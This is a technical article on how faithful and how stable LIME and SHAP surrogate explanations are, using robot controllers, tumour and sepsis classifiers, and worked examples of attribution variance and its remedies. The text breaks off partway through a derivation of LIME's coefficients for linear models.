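# Fidelity and Stability of LIME and SHAP Explanations for Robot Controllers and Classifiers

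## What a local surrogate explanation is and how its quality is measured

A local surrogate explanation uses a simple model to explain one output of a complicated model. The method alters the input many times, records the complicated model's output for each version, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those outputs. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. Each coefficient is an attribution, the number assigned to one input feature for one decision. The method treats the complicated model as a black box, only feeding it inputs and reading its outputs, so the same software can explain a random forest, an image network or a robot's controller. The two best-known methods of this kind are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017.

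*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines fidelity as how accurately an interpretable model imitates a black box, scored against the black box's own outputs, whether those are right or wrong. A surrogate with high fidelity may therefore reproduce a robot's decisions closely without showing their decision basis, meaning the inputs the output depends on and how they are combined. Computing the surrogate a second time may also give a different result, leaving it unclear which of the two to believe.

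### Inputs and outputs of robot classifiers and controllers

A robot's classifier takes in sensor data, such as a camera image, a lidar point cloud or a list of joint readings, and outputs a score for each class. LIME and SHAP both explain a single number at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, therefore treats each class separately. For example, if the function f to be explained is the probability of "pedestrian", the probability of "cyclist" gets a separate explanation.

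A controller's policy is the function that maps the robot's situation to an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a deterministic policy as mapping each state to one action, and a stochastic policy as mapping each state to a probability distribution over actions. A robot seldom has access to its full state, so its policy instead receives an observation, which is a partial list of readings.

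Many robots need several continuous actions at once, typically one torque per joint. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated robots as test cases, ranging from a swimmer with 8 observations and 2 actions to a four-legged "Ant" with 27 observations and 8 actions. Each action is a separate function of the same observations and has its own set of attributions, because an input that raises the torque at one joint may lower it at another and leave a third unchanged. For the Ant, this gives 27 × 8 = 216 attributions per time step. Producing a single ranking of the inputs requires combining the eight sets. If positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum, an input that drives two joints in opposite directions will appear to have no effect.

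These attributions explain the action, not its consequences. An input can strongly affect the torque at one instant but barely affect whether the robot stays upright. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that one could also apply Shapley values to the return, the reward the robot collects over a whole episode, though this takes more computation.

### The LIME algorithm

LIME works in four steps.

1. Alter the input. For an image, LIME first groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels and gives each patch a switch: 1 leaves the patch as it is and 0 greys it out. The explained image x is then a row of ones, written x′. LIME picks at random how many switches stay on, and which, and builds the corresponding image z from the row of switches z′.
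2. Query the model. The black box returns an output f(z) for every altered image.
3. Weight the samples. Each sample gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. Fit a sparse linear model g(z′) = w · z′ to the weighted samples. Its coefficients w are the attributions.

The explanation is the model g that minimises

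L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over all samples. L is the price of unfaithfulness and Ω the price of complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity as soon as g uses more than K features, which keeps the explanation short enough to read but makes the problem intractable to solve exactly. They approximate it. A lasso regression (one that penalises the size of the coefficients and drives most of them to zero) selects K features, and ordinary least squares then fits their weights. In 2016 the procedure took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

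Many controllers take tables of numbers as input, and these must be altered in another way because a distance reading can't simply be switched off. In *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, Gruber and Kopper describe the common solution of drawing numerical features from a normal distribution. If that distribution takes its mean from the training data, the samples gather around the average input instead of the one being explained, and only the weights make the surrogate local. Gruber and Kopper also rightly complain that the user must define the neighbourhood (the set of altered or nearby inputs on which the surrogate is fitted or tested), and that an explanation that depends heavily on such settings deserves little trust. Because the samples are random, the coefficients also vary somewhat from run to run.

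### Shapley values, KernelSHAP and background data

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The features take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the payout. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are known, and M for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

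φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i brings about when the features arrive one at a time, over all orders of arrival.

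*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions plus a base value φ₀ sum exactly to f(x). Missingness means that an absent feature has an attribution of zero. Consistency means that a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features.

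Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the definition of v(S) must specify how to handle missing features. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known features. In practice, KernelSHAP, their estimator for arbitrary models, assumes that the features are independent and replaces missing ones with values from a stored set of inputs, called background data. The base value φ₀ is then the average output on the background data. Engelhardt and colleagues describe a policy's action as the average action plus the attributions of all observations. Attributions therefore depend on the background data, which someone has to choose. When inputs are correlated, replacing missing features this way can also produce combinations of readings that the robot would never meet.

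Computing the formula directly takes a number of sets that doubles with every feature. KernelSHAP uses a regression instead. It describes each altered input by a row z of ones (feature kept) and zeros (feature replaced from the background), and fits g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ by least squares with the weights

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

Here |z| is the number of features kept, and C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite when all features are kept or all are replaced, which forces g to be exact at those two points. Lundberg and Lee showed that with these weights, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples the rows, and *FastSHAP* (2021) notes that KernelSHAP often needs many samples for an accurate estimate.

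KernelSHAP is therefore a surrogate: it fits a linear model to a black box's responses to altered versions of one input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) derives it as a local linear approximation with on/off perturbations and a squared error. But it is local only in a loose sense. With four features, a row that keeps one original value and takes the other three from the background has weight 0.25, the same as a row that keeps three, while a row that keeps two has weight 0.125. The surrogate g also doesn't model small changes to a feature. Its variables only record whether each feature is kept or replaced, so it gives no prediction for a distance reading of 1.1 metres in place of 1.

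### A worked example: the speed of a robot near a person

Let a mobile robot's speed, in metres per second, be

f(d, h) = min(d, 2) × (1 − h)

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and h is 1 if the robot detects a person and 0 if not. The robot speeds up with free space, up to 2 m/s, and stops for people. It now has an obstacle at 1 metre and a person in view, so d = 1, h = 1 and the speed is 0. The background is a single input, an open and empty floor with d = 2 and h = 0, where the speed is 2.

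There are two orders in which to bring in the actual values. If distance comes first, the speed drops from 2 to 1, and the person then takes it from 1 to 0. If the person comes first, the speed drops from 2 to 0 at once, and the distance changes nothing. Averaging gives

φ for distance = ½ × (−1 + 0) = −0.5
φ for the person = ½ × (−1 − 2) = −1.5

The two attributions add up to −2, the whole difference between the robot's speed and the background speed. KernelSHAP's regression gives the same attributions. Its constraints fix φ₀ = 2 and make the two attributions sum to −2. The two remaining rows have equal weight, and the least-squares solution is −0.5 and −1.5.

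With a person in view, the speed is 0 whether the obstacle is at 0.9, 1 or 1.1 metres, so the slope of f in d is zero. This is consistent with the Shapley value of −0.5, which is the part of the gap between this speed and the open-floor speed attributed to distance, averaged over both orders. The slope is instead the effect of a small change in distance from the current position. An engineer who reads −0.5 as a slope will expect the robot to move off when the obstacle comes closer, but the robot will stand still.

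The attributions depend on the background as much as on the model. If the stored input is d = 2 with a person present, the speed is 0 before and after, so both attributions are zero, even though the person detector is holding the robot in place. If the stored input is a cramped but empty corridor with d = 0.5 and h = 0, distance receives +0.25 and the person −0.75. The attribution to distance has changed sign, although the robot and its situation are the same.

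LIME's coefficients depend on its kernel width. Suppose LIME tries each of the four on/off combinations once, replaces switched-off features with their open-floor values, keeps both features in the surrogate, and sets D² to the number of features replaced. With a very wide kernel, all four combinations count equally, and the coefficients are −0.5 for distance and −1.5 for the person, the same as SHAP's. With σ = 0.5, they are −0.02 and −1.02, close to the values found by changing one input at a time. The first two surrogates below have the same coefficients and differ only in their constant term.

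| Distance used | Person input used | Robot's speed | KernelSHAP surrogate | Equal-weight LIME surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | 1 (actual) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 (actual) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 (actual) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |

### Measures of fidelity

The usual measure of fit is the coefficient of determination, R². In its weighted form it is

R² = 1 − Σ wⱼ (f(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))² / Σ wⱼ (f(zⱼ) − m)²

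where wⱼ is the weight of sample zⱼ and m is the weighted mean of the black box's outputs. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means that g does no better than a constant, and a negative value means that it does worse. Papers that report "R²" do not all report this quantity. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, leave the weights out. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, who adapted LIME to lidar-type data, print a "weighted" version in which the weights enter only through the mean.

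R² also overstates how well a surrogate fits when the sample is small. Tan and Kotthaus correct for this with adjusted R², 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1), where n is the number of samples and p is the number of fitted features. The equal-weight surrogate in the table has an R² of 0.91, but with four samples and two features, its adjusted value is 0.73. A cleaner remedy is to test the surrogate on points not used in the fit, as *ABLE* (2025) does by splitting the neighbourhood into training and evaluation sets.

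Point fidelity is agreement on the explained input alone, and its error is |f(x) − g(x)|. This is a minimal requirement, and for SHAP it provides no evidence of the surrogate's quality, since local accuracy makes the error zero by construction. The KernelSHAP surrogate in the table is exact for the actual input and the background, but wrong by half a metre per second for both inputs in between. LIME does not guarantee zero error on the explained input. For example, the equal-weight surrogate assigns the stationary robot a speed of −0.25.

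Neighbourhood fidelity is agreement over the surroundings of x. R² can serve for it, and so can the root mean squared error,

RMSE = √( (1/m) Σ (f(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))² )

over m test samples, which has the advantage of being in the units of the output. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) computes it on 50,000 synthetic samples within a set radius of the explained input. The result depends on how one draws the neighbourhood. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) varied the radius for LIME on a small artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons and found the fit markedly worse close to the input than at a wider scale, because features with a global influence had shaped the surrogate. That is an awkward result for a method whose selling point is locality, and a single score over a wide neighbourhood would have hidden it. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a variant of LIME for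 medical images, reports that exchanging one distance measure for another in the weighting can change the measured fidelity as well.

### Why high fidelity does not establish the decision basis

The speed controller shows how a surrogate can have high fidelity but give a poor explanation. Suppose every sample in the neighbourhood has a person present and only the distance varies. The robot's speed is then always 0, so a surrogate that returns 0 everywhere has no error. (R² is undefined here because the outputs do not vary, which makes its denominator zero.) Yet this surrogate gives both inputs an attribution of zero, including the person's presence, which stopped the robot. Measuring fidelity does not catch this mistake because fidelity only reflects the effects of inputs that vary in the neighbourhood.

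Two surrogates can also both fit well while giving different explanations. The equal-weight version of LIME attributes −0.5 to distance and has a weighted R² of 0.91 over its own neighbourhood. The narrow version, with σ = 0.5, attributes almost nothing to distance and has a weighted R² of 0.98 over its own. Both values are correct for their respective weights, but an engineer cannot use them to decide which explanation to use. Both surrogates are also sums of two terms, whereas the controller multiplies, so distance counts only when nobody is in view. That condition is part of the decision basis, and such a sum cannot express it with any choice of coefficients.

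Correlated inputs can cause the same problem. If a heat sensor rises and falls with the person detector in every sample, a surrogate that uses the heat sensor will fit just as well as one that uses the person detector, even if the controller never reads the heat sensor. The surrogate's features may also be unable to express what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which a surrogate cannot explain by switching image patches on and off because sepia tone is a property of the whole image.

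Low fidelity is a reason to distrust a surrogate as a stand-in for the model, but it does not show that the inputs the surrogate names had no effect on the model's output. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits the fidelity error into a part from inside a region anchored to the explained input and a part from outside it. An explanation can be accurate inside the region, where it is relevant, and still receive a poor overall score because of errors outside it.

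### Removal tests and agreement between methods

A removal test puts the question to the model directly. One hides a set of features S and measures

Δ(S) = f(x) − f(x with S hidden)

or, for a robot in operation, the change in its performance. Tan and Kotthaus spell out what ought to happen: hiding a feature with a positive attribution should lower the output or leave it alone, and hiding one with a negative attribution should raise it or leave it alone. Lundberg and Lee ran a test of this type on handwritten digits. For each method they masked the 20% of pixels that its attributions marked as best suited to turning an 8 into a 3, and compared how far the network's log odds shifted over 20 images. Because the test needs only a ranking of features, it applies to explanations that have no surrogate at all.

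Removing one feature at a time misses the effects of features that work jointly or substitute for one another. In the speed example, replacing the distance with its background value leaves the speed at 0, so Δ is 0, while replacing the person input gives a Δ of −1. These effects add up to −1, but replacing both features together gives −2. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem in 2016 when they compared LIME with a greedy procedure that removes the most influential word first. The greedy procedure did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing a single feature often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

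Hiding part of an input is also difficult. Tan and Kotthaus argue that setting pixels to zero still leaves a contour that a network may pick up, and that setting points in a point cloud to zero gathers them into a new shape. They delete the points instead, which works because point-cloud networks accept inputs of varying size. Most other models need inputs of a fixed size, so for them a large Δ may show only that the model reacts to strange inputs.

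Another check is to compare two explanations of the same decision. For attribution vectors a and b one can take the cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

or the rank correlation 1 − 6 Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)² / (M(M² − 1)), where rᵢ and sᵢ are the ranks of feature i in the two explanations and there are no ties. The cosine is easily satisfied. SHAP's explanation of the speed controller and that of the narrow version of LIME have a cosine of 0.95, and they rank the two inputs alike, yet they disagree on whether distance had any appreciable part in the decision. One large shared attribution is enough to swamp the rest.

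LIME and SHAP can disagree without either having failed. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the Shapley kernel and LIME's exponential kernel distribute non-linear effects differently among the features, as they do here. Agreement is weak evidence that their explanations are correct when both methods grey out the same patches or draw on the same background data, because they then share any errors those replacements cause.

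### Measures of stability

Run-to-run stability measures how similar repeated explanations of the same input are. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compute R explanations E₁(x), …, E_R(x) from separate random samples and average the cosine similarity over all R(R − 1)/2 pairs. They give its range as 0 to 1, although cosine similarity is negative when two explanations point in opposite directions. The score ignores the size of the attributions, so an explanation whose attributions all double from one run to the next counts as perfectly stable. For short lists of top features, the Jaccard index, which *ABLE* uses, is easier to interpret. It is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

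SHAP explanations also vary with the background data. On hospital records from the MIMIC-III database, *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP values and variable rankings fluctuated from one randomly drawn background set to another. The fluctuation shrank as the sets grew, and the rankings were steadier at the top and bottom than in the middle. Fixing the background set removes this variation from the stability score, but the explanations still depend on the set chosen. A high stability score is not evidence of correctness, because a method that always returned the same list of features, whatever the model, would score 1.

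Input stability asks whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call their measure regularity: the average cosine similarity between the explanation of x and the explanations of its k nearest neighbours in the data,

(1/k) Σ cos(E(x), E(xⱼ))

A low regularity score may mean that the method is erratic, or that the model behaves differently at x and at its neighbours, in which case a faithful explanation has to change too. For example, at a distance of 1 metre, the slope of the robot's speed with respect to distance is 1 on an empty floor and 0 once a person appears. A local explanation that varied smoothly across that switch would score better on regularity but would be wrong about one of the two situations.

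## Repeated LIME runs on one prediction

LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same prediction can select different features. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, tested this on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which has 30 measurements for each of 569 tumour samples. They trained a random forest of 500 trees on 80% of the samples to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, and it classified about 95% of the rest correctly. They then ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 new altered inputs and five selected features per run. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed between runs. The other two places varied considerably.

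The forest, the tumour and the settings stayed fixed, so only LIME's random sampling could change the explanation. On a moving robot, sensor noise and a changing scene would also affect it. LIME samples the same way for any classifier that takes a table of numbers as input, including one that predicts from joint readings whether a robot hand will drop an object.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated LIME 20 times on one tumour and computed the Jaccard index for lists of one to five features. It was 0.61 for the first feature alone and 1.0 for the first two. The same two features therefore always came first, but their order varied; a split of 15 runs to 5 would give 0.61. The first feature was less stable for this tumour than on average. Over 50 tumours, the index averaged 0.90 for the first feature and 0.80 for the full list of five. LIME was much less stable on a recurrent network that predicts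 sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 medical variables, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. Over 50 patients, the index averaged 0.54 for the first feature and 0.34 for the list of five, so two runs typically shared only two or three features out of five. A robot policy that uses a window of past sensor values has the same kind of input.

### Why the runs differ

Random sampling alone would not make LIME's coefficients vary between runs if the black box were linear. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) point out in *OptiLIME* that the sampled outputs contain no noise, because they come straight from the model. An ordinary least-squares fit to a linear model would therefore recover the same coefficients from any sufficiently large sample. A random forest's output, however, jumps at thresholds, so the error of a linear surrogate varies from point to point. These errors act like measurement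 noise, making the fitted coefficients depend on which points LIME draws.

Selecting features by lasso adds to the variation. The lasso brings features in one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. Early on, this remainder still contains the effects of all the features waiting to come in, and chance correlations can decide which is next. Zhou and colleagues show this with a noise-free model,

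y = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃

where the inputs are independent. With 1,000 samples, x₃ entered before x₂ in about 20% of runs. Least squares on all three features would have returned 1, 0.75 and 0.7 every time, so the selection step is entirely to blame. If LIME could keep only two features, it would drop the second most important one in a fifth of its runs.

The proximity weights can also be so narrow that few samples affect the fit. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, analysed LIME for images with a kernel width of σ = 0.25 and a squared distance equal to the number of hidden superpixels. A sample with k hidden superpixels then has the weight exp(−16k). In an image of 20 superpixels, a typical sample hides ten and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and even a sample that hides one has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷. Only about 2 in 100,000 samples hide at most one. The weighted errors become so small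 that the penalty on the size of the coefficients, which LIME's image version includes, dominates the fit and pushes all the attributions towards zero, leaving their order largely to chance. In one example, two runs with 16,384 samples each had a Jaccard index below 0.4. Removing the weights made LIME more stable at narrow widths, while removing the penalty helped only a little.

How serious this is depends on the distance measure. With cosine distance, an image with half its patches hidden lies 0.29 from the original, and the same formula with σ = 0.25 gives it a weight of about 0.25. For tables of numbers, *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) gives the default width for m features as 0.75√m, with the kernel exp(−d²/2κ²), where d is the distance and κ the width. If LIME samples around the explained input in standardised units, the average squared distance is m, and a sample at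 distance √m has a weight of 0.41 whatever the number of features. At that default, narrow weights are an unlikely cause of the variation in the breast-cancer explanations, and random misses and the lasso are more likely causes.

### How many samples it takes to order two features

Suppose that two features have true slopes of 0.10 and 0.08, that the inputs are independent with unit variance, and that the surrogate's misses have a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose also that every sample has the same weight and that the misses are independent of the inputs. The standard error of a slope, which is how far it typically strays from its true value between runs, is

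SE = 0.3 / √n

With n = 100 samples, the standard error of each slope is 0.03. The errors in the two slopes are independent, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042. The true difference is 0.02, or 0.47 standard errors. A normal variable falls more than 0.47 standard deviations below its mean with a probability of 0.32, so LIME ranks the two features in the wrong order in about 32% of runs. With 5,000 samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.006, the true difference is 3.33 standard errors, and LIME reverses the order in about 0.04% of runs.

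| Samples | Standard error of the difference | Runs with the order reversed | Time at 1 ms per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.060 | 37% | 0.05 s |
| 100 | 0.042 | 32% | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 7% | 1 s |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.04% | 5 s |

Separating close slopes takes many samples, because halving the difference between them quadruples the number needed. With slopes of 0.10 and 0.09, even 5,000 samples leave the order reversed in about 5% of runs. Narrow weights increase the number needed further. If only one sample in fifty has appreciable weight, 5,000 queries provide only 100 useful samples.

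A robot that makes 20 decisions a second has 50 milliseconds for each. If its controller answers a query in one millisecond, LIME can run only 50 queries in that time, which makes its ranking little better than chance. Running 5,000 queries one after another takes five seconds, during which the robot makes another 100 decisions and, at 1 m/s, moves five metres. A graphics processor can shorten the wait by processing many altered inputs at once, but explaining every decision would still require 100,000 queries per second. Large image networks are slower. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *BayLIME* that LIME's run time on Google's Inception V3 grew linearly with the number of samples, and that only about 100 samples fit into 20 seconds. At that rate, 5,000 samples would take nearly 17 minutes.

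### Two indices for detecting unstable explanations

A single explanation cannot show this variation, so Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose running LIME several times and computing two scores from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap between runs. They tested both indices on a model of loan defaults, with ten LIME runs and seven selected features per run. One choice of kernel width and penalty gave high scores and another gave low ones. Computing the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

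A low score on either index is a good reason to reject an explanation, but the CSI can stay high even when the estimates vary widely, because its intervals widen as the number of samples falls and so still overlap. If the standard-error formula holds, the intervals from two runs fail to overlap only when the estimates differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, which happens in about 0.6% of pairs. In the example with 100 samples, the CSI would be about 99, and the VSI would be 100 as long as both features stayed in the list, even though the ranking reverses in a third of the runs. A claim about which feature mattered most therefore needs a separate check of the order.

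### Remedies and their measured gains

The standard error of a slope falls when the samples are more numerous or more widely spread, and OptiLIME uses the spread. A wider kernel gives distant samples more weight, which makes the coefficients more stable but lowers R², because the linear fit has to cover more of the model's curvature. Visani and colleagues confirmed that widening the kernel raised the CSI and lowered R² at every point of a small one-feature dataset. In OptiLIME, the user sets a target R², such as 0.9, and an automatic search finds the widest kernel that still reaches it.

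The OptiLIME paper tests its search on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 clinical measurements. Explaining the predictions for two people took 123 and 147 seconds. For one of them, the model was apparently so curved that only a narrow kernel reached the target R², and both stability indices were low. OptiLIME finds the most stable explanation available at a chosen fidelity, but that explanation may still be unstable. If the user accepts a lower R² to gain stability, the surrogate describes a larger region and is less informative about the decision being explained.

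S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, increases the number of samples until the order of selection is reliable. Whenever the lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates. It accepts the leader if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z √(2v/n)

where ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the candidates' correlations with the unexplained remainder, v is the variance of their difference per sample, and Z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor 2 allows for sampling error both in the present run and in a hypothetical repeat. If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many samples would pass it, draws them and starts again. Applied to the slopes in the example, where v = 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, the rule requires about 2,400 samples.

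The gains were large, as the average Jaccard indices over 50 cases show.

| Features in the list | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

S-LIME used up to 10,000 samples per explanation for the breast cancer data and up to 100,000 for the sepsis data, compared with 1,000 for LIME. Zhou and colleagues set these caps because two equally important features would otherwise keep the procedure running indefinitely. S-LIME is too slow for a robot in motion, but it suits the analysis of a recorded incident, where an hour of computing is acceptable.

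BayLIME works with few samples by adding prior knowledge. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal weights, its coefficient is

λ / (λ + αwn) · μ₀ + αwn / (λ + αwn) · β̂

where μ₀ is the prior estimate, λ is the number of samples the prior counts for, β̂ is the estimate from the n new samples, w is their weight and α their precision. The prior is the same in every run, so the more it counts, the less the result varies. Zhao and colleagues took priors from explanations of similar inputs, from another explanation method and from a tool that searches networks for hidden triggers. In 200 repeated explanations of house-price predictions, informative priors raised the agreement between runs, most clearly with few samples. Without an informative prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME.

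A wrong prior also makes the explanation more consistent. In the two-slope example, with 100 samples, a prior that counts for 200 samples and αw = 1, a prior with both slopes right cuts the share of runs that order them wrongly from 32% to 8%. A prior with the slopes swapped raises that share to 68%, and if it counts for 2,000 samples, practically every run gets the order wrong. Zhao and colleagues call such an explanation "consistently and robustly bad". An imperfect prior can still improve accuracy slightly. On two traffic-sign networks with planted triggers, the tool's estimate of the trigger's location overlapped the true one by 0% and 15%. Adding that estimate to LIME as a prior raised the overlap from 38.5% to 40.6% for one network and from 59.9% to 63.7% for the other.

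GLIME changes how LIME draws its samples. One version, GLIME-Binomial, draws nearby samples more often instead of giving them more weight, so every sample counts equally. With enough samples, its explanation approaches LIME's. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, makes small random changes to the image instead of hiding patches. Tan and colleagues tested both versions on 100 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25. LIME's Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was only about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples, while both versions of GLIME were stable with 200 to 400.

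The GLIME-Binomial result at this width calls for caution because the method almost never hides a patch. By the paper's formula, each patch stays visible with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁶), so it is hidden about once in nine million draws. For an image of 20 patches, fewer than one in a thousand runs of 400 samples would hide any patch. A surrogate fitted to 400 copies of the same image would be perfectly stable but would contain no information about the patches. The result at σ = 1 is better evidence for the method, because each patch stays visible with probability 0.73 and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME.

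Green LIME, the most recent of these methods, chooses the sample points by optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics concerned with getting the most information from a fixed number of observations. For a single feature, the best design is two points equally far from the explained input, one on each side. Querying the same point twice would return the same output, so Stadler and colleagues scatter the remaining samples closely around these two. They compared the method with LIME at 11 points on a one-feature curve, using 10 samples per explanation and 100 runs per point. On average, Green LIME's surrogates matched the model better at almost every point.

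This result is promising for robots, where each query takes time, but the test was easy because the curve was smooth and had only one feature. The scores also measured fidelity, not agreement between runs. Stadler and colleagues took their kernel widths from OptiLIME's procedure, which runs LIME many times, so the count of 10 samples leaves out the slowest step.

### Fixing the random seed

A remedy that takes much less computation is to fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. LIME then uses the same samples every time and returns the same explanation, as Stadler and colleagues mention in passing. This helps an investigator reproduce an explanation from a robot's log, but it does not make the explanation more accurate. In the example with 100 samples, 32% of seeds give the wrong order, and if one of them is fixed, LIME gives the wrong order every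 time. The run-to-run stability score is then perfect, but it no longer measures how much the explanation depends on the random samples, because every run uses the same ones.

Reporting only one fixed seed also conceals how much the ranking depends on the choice of seed. Someone who wants the second feature to rank first has a 98% chance of finding at least one seed that puts it there by trying ten. Versions of LIME that avoid random sampling have a similar weakness. DLIME, for example, fits the surrogate to existing training data near the explained input. Visani and colleagues warn that it may approximate the model badly where training points are scarce, and for a robot those are the unusual situations in which an explanation matters most.

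Running LIME with several seeds and reporting the spread is more informative than running it once. From slopes of 0.10 ± 0.03 and 0.08 ± 0.03, an engineer can see that both features probably matter but that 100 samples are too few to rank them. A narrow spread shows only that the slopes are similar across seeds. Checking whether they are correct requires a model whose coefficients are known in advance.

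## Tests in which the correct explanation is known

Fidelity and stability scores do not measure whether an explanation correctly identifies what a model bases its decisions on. To check this, testers need a model for which the answer is already known, because someone either wrote the model as a formula or trained it to rely on a particular signal. If such a model ignores temperature, an explanation that includes temperature as a reason for a decision is wrong, however well its surrogate fits the model.

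Failure on a simple known model is strong evidence against an explanation method. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, ask how anyone could trust a method on a deep network if it cannot explain a linear model. Success is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a real controller may be complicated in ways that the test model was not.

### Synthetic data with known local rules

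Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on synthetic data with a known labelling rule. They drew eight features, numbered 0 to 7, uniformly between 0 and 1. A decision tree split the inputs into six regions using the first three features. In each region, a different linear rule set the label, with a coefficient of 1 for three of the eight features. They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosting model on these data, then ran LIME 100 times on one point in each region, keeping three features per run.

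LIME found the features that the tree used for splitting but largely missed the ones that set the label within a region. For the forest, it did worst in regions 3 to 5. LIME missed these features because it sampled too widely. By default, it draws samples around the point with the standard deviation of the training data, which is 0.29 for a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the point lies 0.25 from a split, about 19% of the samples land on the other side, where a different rule applies, so the splitting feature looks important. When Zhang and colleagues cut the standard deviation to a tenth for the point in region 5, LIME recovered the local features 5, 6 and 7. Feature 0, a splitting feature, dropped out of the forest's explanation but stayed in that of the gradient-boosting model.

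The default explanation was partly right, because the splitting features do affect the decision. A large enough change in one of them moves the point to another region. But a user who wants to know which rule applied at this point gets the wrong features, and LIME's output includes no warning. Zhang and colleagues advise users to choose the width deliberately. They could tell that the narrower setting was better only because they knew the coefficients.

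The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the known coefficients describe the data, but LIME explained models trained on the data, which may have learned the local rules badly. This objection does not apply to region 5, where LIME could hardly have recovered features 5 to 7 if the models had not used them. Second, the printed labelling rule assigns the label 1 whenever the weighted sum is at least zero, so every input would be labelled 1 if the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the other coefficients are zero. The data presumably came from a slightly different rule.

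### LIME's coefficients for a linear model

For a linear black box, one can calculate what LIME will return. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows, so sampling variance plays no part in the result. They assume that

- the model is f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b;
- the samples come from a normal distribution with mean μⱼ for feature j and the same standard deviation σ for every feature;
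- each sample has the weight exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is its distance from the explained input ξ and ν is the kernel width;
- LIME fits the surrogate by least squares, with no penalty and no selection of features.

They keep the binning used by LIME's standard software for tables, which cuts the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles. For each feature, the surrogate receives only a 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the explained input and a 0 otherwise. The explanation therefore refers to "distance between 0.8 and 1.5 metres" instead of "distance".

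With many samples, the coefficient of feature j approaches

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / [αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)]

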